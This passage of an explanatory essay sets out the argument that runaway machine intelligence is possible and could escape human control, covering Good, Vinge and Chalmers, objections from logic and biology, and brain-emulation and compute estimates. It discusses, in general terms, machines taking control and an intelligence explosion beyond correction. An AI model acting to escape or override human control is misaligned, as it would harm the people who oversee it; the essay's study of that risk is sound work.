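# The case that runaway machine intelligence is possible and dangerous, and the precautionary case for studying it early

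## The argument and its parts

Runaway machine intelligence is machine intelligence that improves faster than people can understand, correct or stop it. Since around 1950, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that it is possible and could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They have also argued that people should study the danger early, before anyone can reliably quantify it. Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Some deny that a machine could ever match a human mind, while others accept that it could and reject only the claim of runaway improvement, so it helps to set out the steps separately.

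In this argument, human-level machine intelligence means a machine that does the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

1. Machine intelligence is possible. Intelligence is the work of a physical system, the brain, and nothing in physics reserves that work for living tissue.
2. Engineers can reach it. People could actually build human-level machine intelligence, whether by copying the brain or by some other route.
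3. It need not stop at the human level. Human ability is where evolution happened to leave one species, and machines could go past it.
4. Improvement can feed on itself. AI research is intellectual work, so good enough AI systems can do it and produce better AI systems, which then do it better. This is recursive self-improvement. If it compresses years of AI progress into months or less, it is an intelligence explosion.
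5. The result could escape human control and do catastrophic harm.
6. A modest probability of that harm already justifies studying it early.

Premises 1 to 5 are claims about the world, while premise 6 is about what people should do. Someone could accept the first five and still reject the sixth, for instance because they think no amount of study would help.

### Where the pieces came from

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the computer. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine while they could. Butler expected the change to take ages. Turing (1951) expected it to happen faster. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he argued that thinking machines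 would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." His argument in that passage does not depend on machines designing better machines. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a milder remark of Turing's from 1951, that people would feel "greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments.

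An early version of the self-improvement step dates from 1949, when the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that automata below a critical level of complexity can only build automata simpler than themselves, while above that level the process can become "explosive". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good turned this sort of idea into the argument people now quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

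The inference is short partly because the definition assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, including design. The definition leaves open how much each generation improves on the one before, and the word "unquestionably" is not an argument about that. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong.

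People who quote the passage often leave out two things that change its tone. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not writing a warning. And his famous line that it would be the last invention people need ever make applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) saw no hope of meeting that condition. He said a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He thought nobody would prevent it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get ahead. His date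 was more careful than Good's. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

### Chalmers's ladder

The version philosophers argue about most is in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*. He set out the argument in steps so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. It uses three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents it.

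These levels do not exactly match the terms above. An average human cannot do the full range of human intellectual work, so Chalmers's AI is a lower bar than human-level machine intelligence. The mouse comparison makes AI++ a much higher bar than superintelligence, so a reader could reasonably accept superintelligence and doubt AI++.

His main support for the step to AI is that a machine could emulate the brain. For the step to AI+, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He points out that biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence all the time but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation doesn't qualify either, since making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always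 be improved, and he expects that one of these will either produce AI or follow soon after it.

The step to AI++ is Good's inference with its hidden assumption stated. Chalmers calls this assumption a proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is a tenth more capable than the last, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, but if the gain starts at a tenth and halves each time, capability levels off about a fifth above where it started.

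Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the IEET, a futurist think tank, that "absent defeaters" meant "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion empty. But in the paper, Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems. A ceiling on intelligence or shrinking gains would not be defeaters, because in those cases the systems never had the capacity and the argument is wrong.

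So the conclusion is substantive, but it concerns what people and machines will be able to do. Prinz (2013) inferred that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers does not really disagree, and thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, may choose not to take the next step.

### Why performance and not consciousness

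All of this assumes that "intelligence" means something we can compare between a person and a machine. It is usually defined by what a system does. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word, and replaced the question with another. Good (1962) explained that Turing avoided metaphysics by treating thinking as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would.

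Chalmers makes the same stipulation for a more specific reason. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind and no real understanding. Even if they are right, the emulation would write the same programs and make the same plans as the person it copies, and it would affect the world through those outputs. An argument about whether machines could get out of control can therefore set aside the question of consciousness.

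The first four premises do not depend on whether the machines would be conscious, but the argument must eventually address the question because the answer affects how bad the outcome would be. In a 1970 article that lukeprog excerpts, Good imagined machines that replaced humanity and carried on a complex society that nobody experienced. He called this a zombie world and put its value at zero.

A harder objection is that intelligence may not be one thing. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and critic of the whole argument, raises it in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). The word can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, or the ability to predict the future correctly. Nobody knows whether intelligence is a quantity that a designer could keep increasing, and human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, so that a cleverer mind would be worse in other ways.

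Chalmers had already tried to make the argument without the word "intelligence" or a way to measure it. His version starts with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. It supposes that people can build a system with more of this capacity than they have, and that any increase in the capacity brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more. It also supposes that large enough gains in programming ability would improve some other capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If these suppositions hold, both capacities will grow at a runaway pace.

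This plausible answer to the charge of vagueness turns a question about definitions into one about correlations, and Chalmers himself calls that second question open. A machine that became superb at programming but stayed mediocre at strategy and at dealing with people would be a kind of runaway intelligence, but perhaps a much less dangerous one.

### Three senses of "possible"

The word "possible" causes more confusion than "intelligence". It can mean that physics allows something, that engineers could achieve it, or that someone is likely to do it soon. Physics allows interstellar travel, for example, but nobody is preparing to go. Much of the disagreement about runaway machines arises because people argue that they are possible in one sense, then draw conclusions that require another.

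| Premise | Sense of "possible" it needs | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine intelligence is possible | Physics allows it | The brain being a physical system |
| 2. Engineers can reach it | Engineers could achieve it | Premise 1 |
| 3. It need not stop at the human level | Physics leaves room above humans, and engineers could use that room | Usually premise 2 |
| 4. Improvement can feed on itself | Engineers could achieve it, where some of the engineers are machines | A system good enough at AI research |
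| 5. It could escape control and do catastrophic harm | Engineers could achieve it, and there is a real chance that someone will | Premise 2, made worse by 3 and 4 |
| 6. Early study is justified | A chance worth worrying about, within the time that study needs to pay off | Premise 5 and a judgement about costs |

The Idle Words talk shows how easily readers can confuse the senses. Before attacking the argument, Cegłowski lays out its six premises: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many kinds of mind are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; a machine mind would run at electronic speed; and it would want to improve itself. The first four concern what physics allows. None of the six is about whether engineers will succeed, or when, so a reader can accept the physics and conclude that disaster will follow without having considered the engineering.

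Chalmers distinguishes the senses more sharply than most. He argued with some confidence that people will have the capacity to build AI within centuries, but he was much more cautious about when it would arrive. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These views are consistent because he says people will use a capacity only given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, which a forecast also has to cover.

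### Which premises lean on which

Rejecting one of the numbered steps does not necessarily defeat the later ones. Superhuman intelligence might come from enhancing human brains or from networks of people and computers, both of which Vinge listed as separate routes. Chalmers noted that self-improvement could also start with a system well below the human level overall if it were good at improving itself, though he doubted that such systems exist.

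The most important link in the argument, from explosion to catastrophe, is weaker than popular accounts suggest. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's explosion and moves directly to the goal of preventing a catastrophe from it. But people long ago described catastrophes that would not require a machine to redesign itself rapidly. lukeprog quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade that rival nations would hand more and more decisions to machines, because a government that held its machine back would lose to one that did not. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous competitive advantages. An explosion would make things worse mainly by leaving people less time to notice and fix mistakes.

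The point is easier to see in symbols. Write H for someone building human-level machine intelligence or better, E for an intelligence explosion following, and C for a catastrophe. Leaving aside harm from weaker machines,

P(C) = P(H) × [P(E given H) × P(C given H and E) + P(no E given H) × P(C given H and no E)].

With made-up numbers, there might be a 50% chance of H, a 10% chance that an explosion follows, and a chance of catastrophe of 20% if it does and 2% if it does not. The total chance of catastrophe is then 1.9%. If a critic proved that explosions cannot happen, the total would fall to 1%, a big drop but still well above zero.

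That matters when reading critics such as Thorstad (2022), who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue it. If he is right, the explosive form of premise 4 fails. How much this reduces the danger depends on the last term in the brackets, which his argument about growth does not settle. An explosion would not necessarily be dangerous either, since it could go well. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results.

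The precautionary conclusion is even easier to separate from the rest of the argument, because it does not require catastrophe to be likely. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. Good argued that even if the chance of having such a machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about it. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

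Chalmers put numbers on the same idea in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. Two of his commentators had objected that other topics, such as environmental catastrophe, were more important. He answered that moving a hundred people away from those topics would hardly affect them. He granted that the hundred people's thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a fair amount of thinking.

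Such a low probability can support the request in large part because the request is only for a hundred salaries. Butler wanted every machine destroyed, and a 1% chance would not persuade anyone to do that without much more argument about what would be lost.

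## The brain as a physical system that software could copy

The claim that machine intelligence is possible starts from the human brain because the brain is an intelligent physical object. If a person's brain runs on ordinary physical causes, software that reproduced those causes closely enough, called a whole brain emulation, would behave as that person does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the argument is about whether anyone could.

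Chalmers sets it out in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers's emulation argument concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless something prevents it. He also had an argument from evolution, but by 2012 he thought it had enough problems that the case for AI should rely mainly on emulation.

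Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be one. To deny that the brain is one too, a critic has to hold that something non-mechanical influences neurons and that nobody could reproduce or imitate it. Chalmers rejects this, although he has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. His argument only needs neurons to fire for physical reasons, which a dualist can accept. He sees little evidence for the stronger form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind controls the brain, but he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

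An emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because it reproduces the person's approximate patterns of behaviour, and intelligence is judged here by behaviour. But a copy of a single person would have only that person's abilities, so human-level machine intelligence would require copies of many different specialists.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the remaining premise, that people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it can simulate anything made of them. The second is that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living tissue. The argument from physics is much stronger, but it is weaker evidence of what anyone could build.

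### From physics to software

In 1936 the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that one universal machine can compute everything a person would naturally call computable. People usually read this as a claim about mathematical procedures, which leaves open whether a computer could match what living tissue does. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned it into a claim about physics. His principle is that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including any object people can experiment on.

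A program perfectly simulates a system if it makes the computer indistinguishable from the system to anyone who prepares the inputs and measures the outputs. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce each output with the same probability. A computer operates by "finite means" if, in each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the rule for the change in full.

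Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics because the possible states of a classical object form a continuum, and there are not enough distinct finite inputs to label them all. Deutsch described a quantum computer instead, and argued that, as far as anyone knew, the forces of nature allowed it to perfectly simulate every real finite system. It is faster than Turing's machine at some tasks, but on whole numbers it computes exactly the same functions.

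Deutsch regarded the principle as empirical, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, because nobody could run the infinitely many programs that might simulate a supposed counterexample. But physicists would have to abandon it if they came to accept a well-tested theory that contradicted it. So it may be coherent to think the brain does something no computer can do, but that view relies on undiscovered physics and carries a large burden of proof.

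The principle also ignores practical limits, since its idealised computer has unlimited memory and time. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) rely on a similar principle in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, but point out that even if it is true, it does not show that simulating a brain is feasible.

Fortunately a useful copy does not have to be perfect. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. Then

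x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that turns each state into the next and g is the rule that produces behaviour. On the roadmap's strict definition, a second system simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also works by the same rule f, once someone has translated between the two sets of states.

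If a simulation had to match a brain's behavior exactly, brains would be impossible to simulate. Three neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until two systems do different things. But real brains contain a lot of random noise, and people can still think. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than this noise. The copy would still drift away from the original, but its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the original could have done. For example, a copy of a chess player could make a different move from hers, as long as it was one she might well have played.

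This is a good reply to the objection that a copy would have to be exact down to the last atom, but it works only if the model's errors partly cancel out, as noise does. If a neuron has 10,000 inputs and each carries a small independent error, the errors add up to about 100 times the size of one, but if the model makes every input slightly too strong, they add up to 10,000 times the size of one. A model could therefore be within the noise at every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) and still get the neuron badly wrong.

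### The objections from logic and meaning

The most ambitious objection rests on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic and has rules a machine could apply, it cannot prove some true sentence of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a computer is in effect such a system, that a person can see that the unprovable sentence is true, and that a person is therefore more than any computer. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and looked for a physical process in the brain that would explain this ability.

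But a person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. That might be easy to know for a small, tidy system. Nobody knows whether the system that describes their own brain is consistent, and people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful. A person can establish that *if* the system is consistent, then the sentence is true, but the system can prove that as well.

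Chalmers, too, thinks Penrose's argument fails, but he also has a reply that works if it succeeds. Penrose thought the brain was a mechanical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can follow. If brains can use such processes, engineers might build devices that do the same. Chalmers gives a similar reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that human minds belong to a class of systems above ordinary computers and that ordinary computers can never create anything in that class. Chalmers answers that if people are natural systems and belong to that class, then natural processes can produce members of it.

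This keeps machine intelligence possible but gives up the claim that software could achieve it. A machine that depends on an exotic physical process might be much harder to copy, speed up or edit than a program, and the later steps of the case for runaway intelligence depend on all three. The evidence for such a process is poor, however. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that delicate quantum states in neurons would break down within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect neural activity, though supporters reply that something might protect these states. Ordinary quantum effects would also not be enough for Penrose, whose argument requires physics that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can simulate. Such effects could make a brain impractical to simulate on a classical computer, but Deutsch's quantum computer could still do it in principle.

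Searle's and Block's objections are different because both philosophers can accept that the copy would behave perfectly. Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book for answering Chinese messages. His answers could convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he is only matching shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, even if the program simulates a brain. Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation up to some length. He argued that it would pass as intelligent but have no more intelligence than a toaster.

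Chalmers stipulates that intelligence means behaviour, which already sets aside Block's and Searle's objections for an argument about effects on the world. The strict definition of emulation above also rules out Block's machine, which gets the right outputs by a process nothing like thinking, because an emulation has to reproduce the rule f, not just its outputs. Searle's objection still applies under that definition. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. But the outputs that matter here are more like sums than rain, because a simulated calculator produces real sums.

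### The objections from biology

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised early AI research, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist in following explicit rules, so programmers who tried to write the rules down would fail. This was a serious problem for the AI of his day, but not much of one for emulation, because the program's rules describe how neurons respond to one another, not how to converse or play chess. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus could accept that the brain is a mechanical system at this lower level, for example a network that learns by adjusting its connections.

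In the *Introduction* to the journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) summarises related worries raised there. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is non-computational, that replacing neurons one by one is conceivable but meaningless in practice, and that understanding and wisdom need consciousness. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings, and that nobody could successfully simulate senses that evolution had honed over hundreds of millions of years.

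Chalmers answers Greenfield by saying that nothing in his argument requires intelligence to be information-processing. He says readers can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout, and copying the brain will still be a way to get it. This reply seems inadequate, because if Greenfield is right that the brain is non-computational, a software copy might lack understanding whichever word we use. A better answer is to ask her which behaviour the copy would lack, and why. If the copied neurons fire as the originals did, the copy's advice will sound as wise as the person's. If they don't, the model is missing some physical process, and how hard that process is to add is a question for neuroscience.

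His answer to Heylighen is more convincing. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give the AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. An emulation of an adult would also start with decades of culture in its memories.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered what an emulated brain would need beyond the brain itself. People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so an emulation would need a body and an environment. In 2008 they thought it was already possible to simulate the movements of a realistic human body on anything from a workstation to a mainframe. A convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second, which is a lot but tiny compared with most of their estimates for the brain. The spinal cord also learns, so an emulation with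 a generic cord instead of the original might spend months, by its own sense of time, in something like rehabilitation. The embodiment view is therefore right that a brain alone is not enough, but simulating the missing parts appears to take much less computation than simulating the brain.

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most general form of the biological objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system whose parts, interactions and even relevant variables keep changing, and that mathematics cannot model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. The point about noise counts against part of this argument, because an emulation does not have to predict the brain in detail. But they could be right that nobody will find workable equations for the brain at any convenient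 level, such as the level of the cell.

Supporters of emulation already list this as a possible reason the project could fail. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail at which a model can ignore everything smaller. A computer has this property, since its logic can be emulated without tracking electrons, but a turbulent fluid doesn't, since nobody can predict its large-scale motion without simulating the small eddies. They concede in their roadmap that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level. It isn't certain that the brain has one, since stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change what an animal does. To justify the word "never", Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that a simulation of the molecules themselves would fail too, or that no other kind of machine could be intelligent.

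Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, made a similar point in the symposium, arguing that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely and that the brain may be too complex to copy soon. Chalmers replied mainly by allowing more time. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would have very good simulations of individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for the remaining structure and a third for the body and environment, and admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". This is a fair defence of "within centuries", but it means that someone could accept the whole emulation argument and expect nothing from it until about 2300.

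### What a copy would take

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to move a brain into a computer, either replacing its parts gradually or scanning it and loading the result. The roadmap concentrates on scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image them. Software would then turn the images into a model, which a large computer would run together with a body and an environment.

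How hard it is to copy a brain in software depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from high-level modules of thought down to quantum interactions. Their estimates for running a human brain in real time at some of these levels are as follows.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Storage, in terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
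| Populations (3) | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network (4) | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology (5) | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolism (6) | Also concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Protein complexes (8) | Also amounts of proteins and the states of their complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
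| Single molecules (10) | The position and motion of each molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

(The factors listed in the roadmap for a spiking network actually multiply to 10¹⁹, so that row may be ten times too low.)

The argument from physics alone does little to show that emulation is practical. It implies that a computer could simulate the brain's molecules, but the bottom row of the table shows that this would take 10⁴³ operations a second. That is more than 10²⁵ times what Fugaku, a billion-dollar supercomputer of 2020, could do, and no sensible forecast of progress reaches it within centuries. Emulation is a practical route only if a much less detailed simulation, from higher up the table, is good enough. That is a claim about neuroscience, and no principle of computation can establish it.

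In an informal poll on how much detail an emulation would need, most workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The computing power required differs by a factor of ten million across those levels. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9. Participants expected scanning to need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. The roadmap estimates that a complete map at slightly finer resolution would take a billion terabytes to store.

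Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a billion-dollar project could run a human-sized spiking network. Their optimistic trend for supercomputers gave about 2008, which was far too early. Twelve years after that date, Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, still short of the 10¹⁸ needed. Their cautious trend gave 2023, which was fairly accurate for computing power, since the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. No human emulation followed, because nobody had a brain scan to run or knew how to turn one into a working model. For electrophysiology, the same cautious trend gives a billion-dollar project around 2049.

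### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumed that powerful enough computers could in principle do what the brain does and tried to estimate how powerful they would need to be. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His question is looser than what it would take to copy a particular person's brain, because any software that did the brain's tasks would count, including software that works nothing like a brain.

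Carlsmith compared estimating the computing power needed to match the brain to planning a bridge by studying the only other bridge on the river. Counting its bricks can tell a builder how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ are needed. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the science is far from settled.

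His preferred method counts signals between cells. A neuron fires, the electrical pulse travels down its branches, and at each synapse it can affect the next neuron. The number of these events per second, times the arithmetic needed to model each one, gives an estimate for the whole brain:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × firings per second × operations per event.

The low and high columns below use Carlsmith's ranges, and the middle column is roughly halfway between them in powers of ten.

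| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Firings per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per event | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The number of operations per event accounts for half of the spread, as much as the synapse count and firing rate combined. It is also the factor least based on measurement. Researchers can count synapses under a microscope and record how often neurons fire, but to find out how many operations an event needs, they have to know which processes in a synapse matter to the brain's function. This is the same unsolved problem as choosing a row in the roadmap's table.

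The uncertainty in this factor is probably wider than the table suggests. Researchers trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron, and the network was so large that scaling it up might imply about 10²¹ operations a second for the brain. At the middle rate of 10¹⁴ events a second, that would be ten million operations per event instead of ten. Carlsmith notes that his range could be too low for this reason, but also that it could be too high, because neurons are noisy and often redundant and a modeller might not need to represent each one. On balance, he found the case for smaller numbers more persuasive.

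The same arithmetic explains most of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the roadmap's. Both use up to 10¹⁵ synapses, and the roadmap's ten operations per update is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. But Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a pulse arrives, while Carlsmith counts operations only when one does, which is at most about once a second. This raises the roadmap's estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. Neither choice is wrong, because the estimates are for different ways of writing the program.

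Learning and the brain's slower chemical signals could add to the total computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith's best guess was that they don't add much, mostly because they are slower, less precise in space or less common than ordinary firing. He calls learning a significant source of uncertainty, however.

Carlsmith also tried a method that avoids modelling neurons. It starts with the computation needed for a job that one part of the brain does and computers can roughly do, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, and scaling up his figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's actual output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, but the networks may well use more computation than the task needs. Carlsmith treats the higher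 figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

Even taken at face value, an estimate like this covers only hardware. In 2020, ten graphics processors at about $10,000 each could together perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but that hardware alone was not enough to produce a human mind. Carlsmith stresses that creating or training the right software is a substantial further challenge.

### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

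The most visible progress has been in mapping. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly 200,000 to 2 million times as many as that cubic millimetre.

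Neither of these maps is an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom count a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts as milestones on the way to one. The next stage is a model that produces a good range of the brain's typical activity, such as sleeping and waking. The stage after that is a model with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, followed by one that resembles a particular individual more than any other. They suggest that people who knew an emulated animal should be able to recognise it.

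The map leaves out many details. Each synapse has a strength, which in many synapses changes over fractions of a second as the neuron fires. Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that control their electrical behaviour. The roadmap lists about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 other signalling chemicals, some of which drift well beyond the synapse that released them, and describes modelling all these interactions as probably crucial. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may process information too. If they do so in fine detail, storage needs rise by at least a factor of ten. A scan of preserved tissue would also lose any information held only in ongoing brain activity. That loss may not matter much, because people recover from comas and from near-drownings in cold water in which brain activity stopped for a while.

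*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, describes the best-known simulation built on the fly map. The map lacks some properties of each neuron, so they modeled every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on live flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part.

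The fly model performed better than a sceptic about wiring diagrams should have expected. This suggests that in short circuits from sensation to movement, the pattern of connections determines much of the behaviour. But the model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and it doesn't learn. It also leaves out hunger, which can make flies with the same wiring behave quite differently towards sugar.

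When someone connects a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, the simulated fly's walking may come mostly from a controller that programmers wrote or trained separately, with the brain model supplying little more than "go" and "turn left". To support a claim that the fly is an emulation, its makers would have to show which behaviour disappears when they scramble the connectome, and whether the model reproduces real fly behaviour that they did not tune it to produce.

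Computing power is not the obstacle here. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modest computers could already simulate a fruit fly's brain, but nobody had a complete map of one until 2024. Even a complete map has not been enough for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had turned it into a model that does everything the worm does. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress since the 2008 roadmap and treats recording brain activity, mapping structure and building the emulation as separate capabilities. This separation makes sense for the worm, because its map was finished long before the recordings that might help modellers fill in what the map leaves out.

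None of this refutes the emulation argument, which doesn't depend on emulation arriving by any particular date. If the brain is a mechanism, and if some manageable level of detail captures what it does, then there is at least one route to machine intelligence that doesn't require a theory of intelligence first. The first condition looks very likely, and the second is plausible but untested at the scale of a human brain. It is less clear whether anybody will take this route, because emulation needs several difficult technologies at once and other kinds of AI may well arrive sooner. Chalmers allowed for this, since he left open how engineers would first achieve AI.

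## Whether engineers can repeat what evolution did

Mutation and natural selection produced human brains without foresight or any understanding of intelligence. Engineers have foresight and some understanding of intelligence, so it seems that they should be able to produce it too, and faster. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people flew.

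Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, set this out as a chain:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. If it is not hard for an evolutionary process, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

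Shulman and Bostrom accept the first and last steps. The two in the middle are much weaker than they look.

### The selection effect

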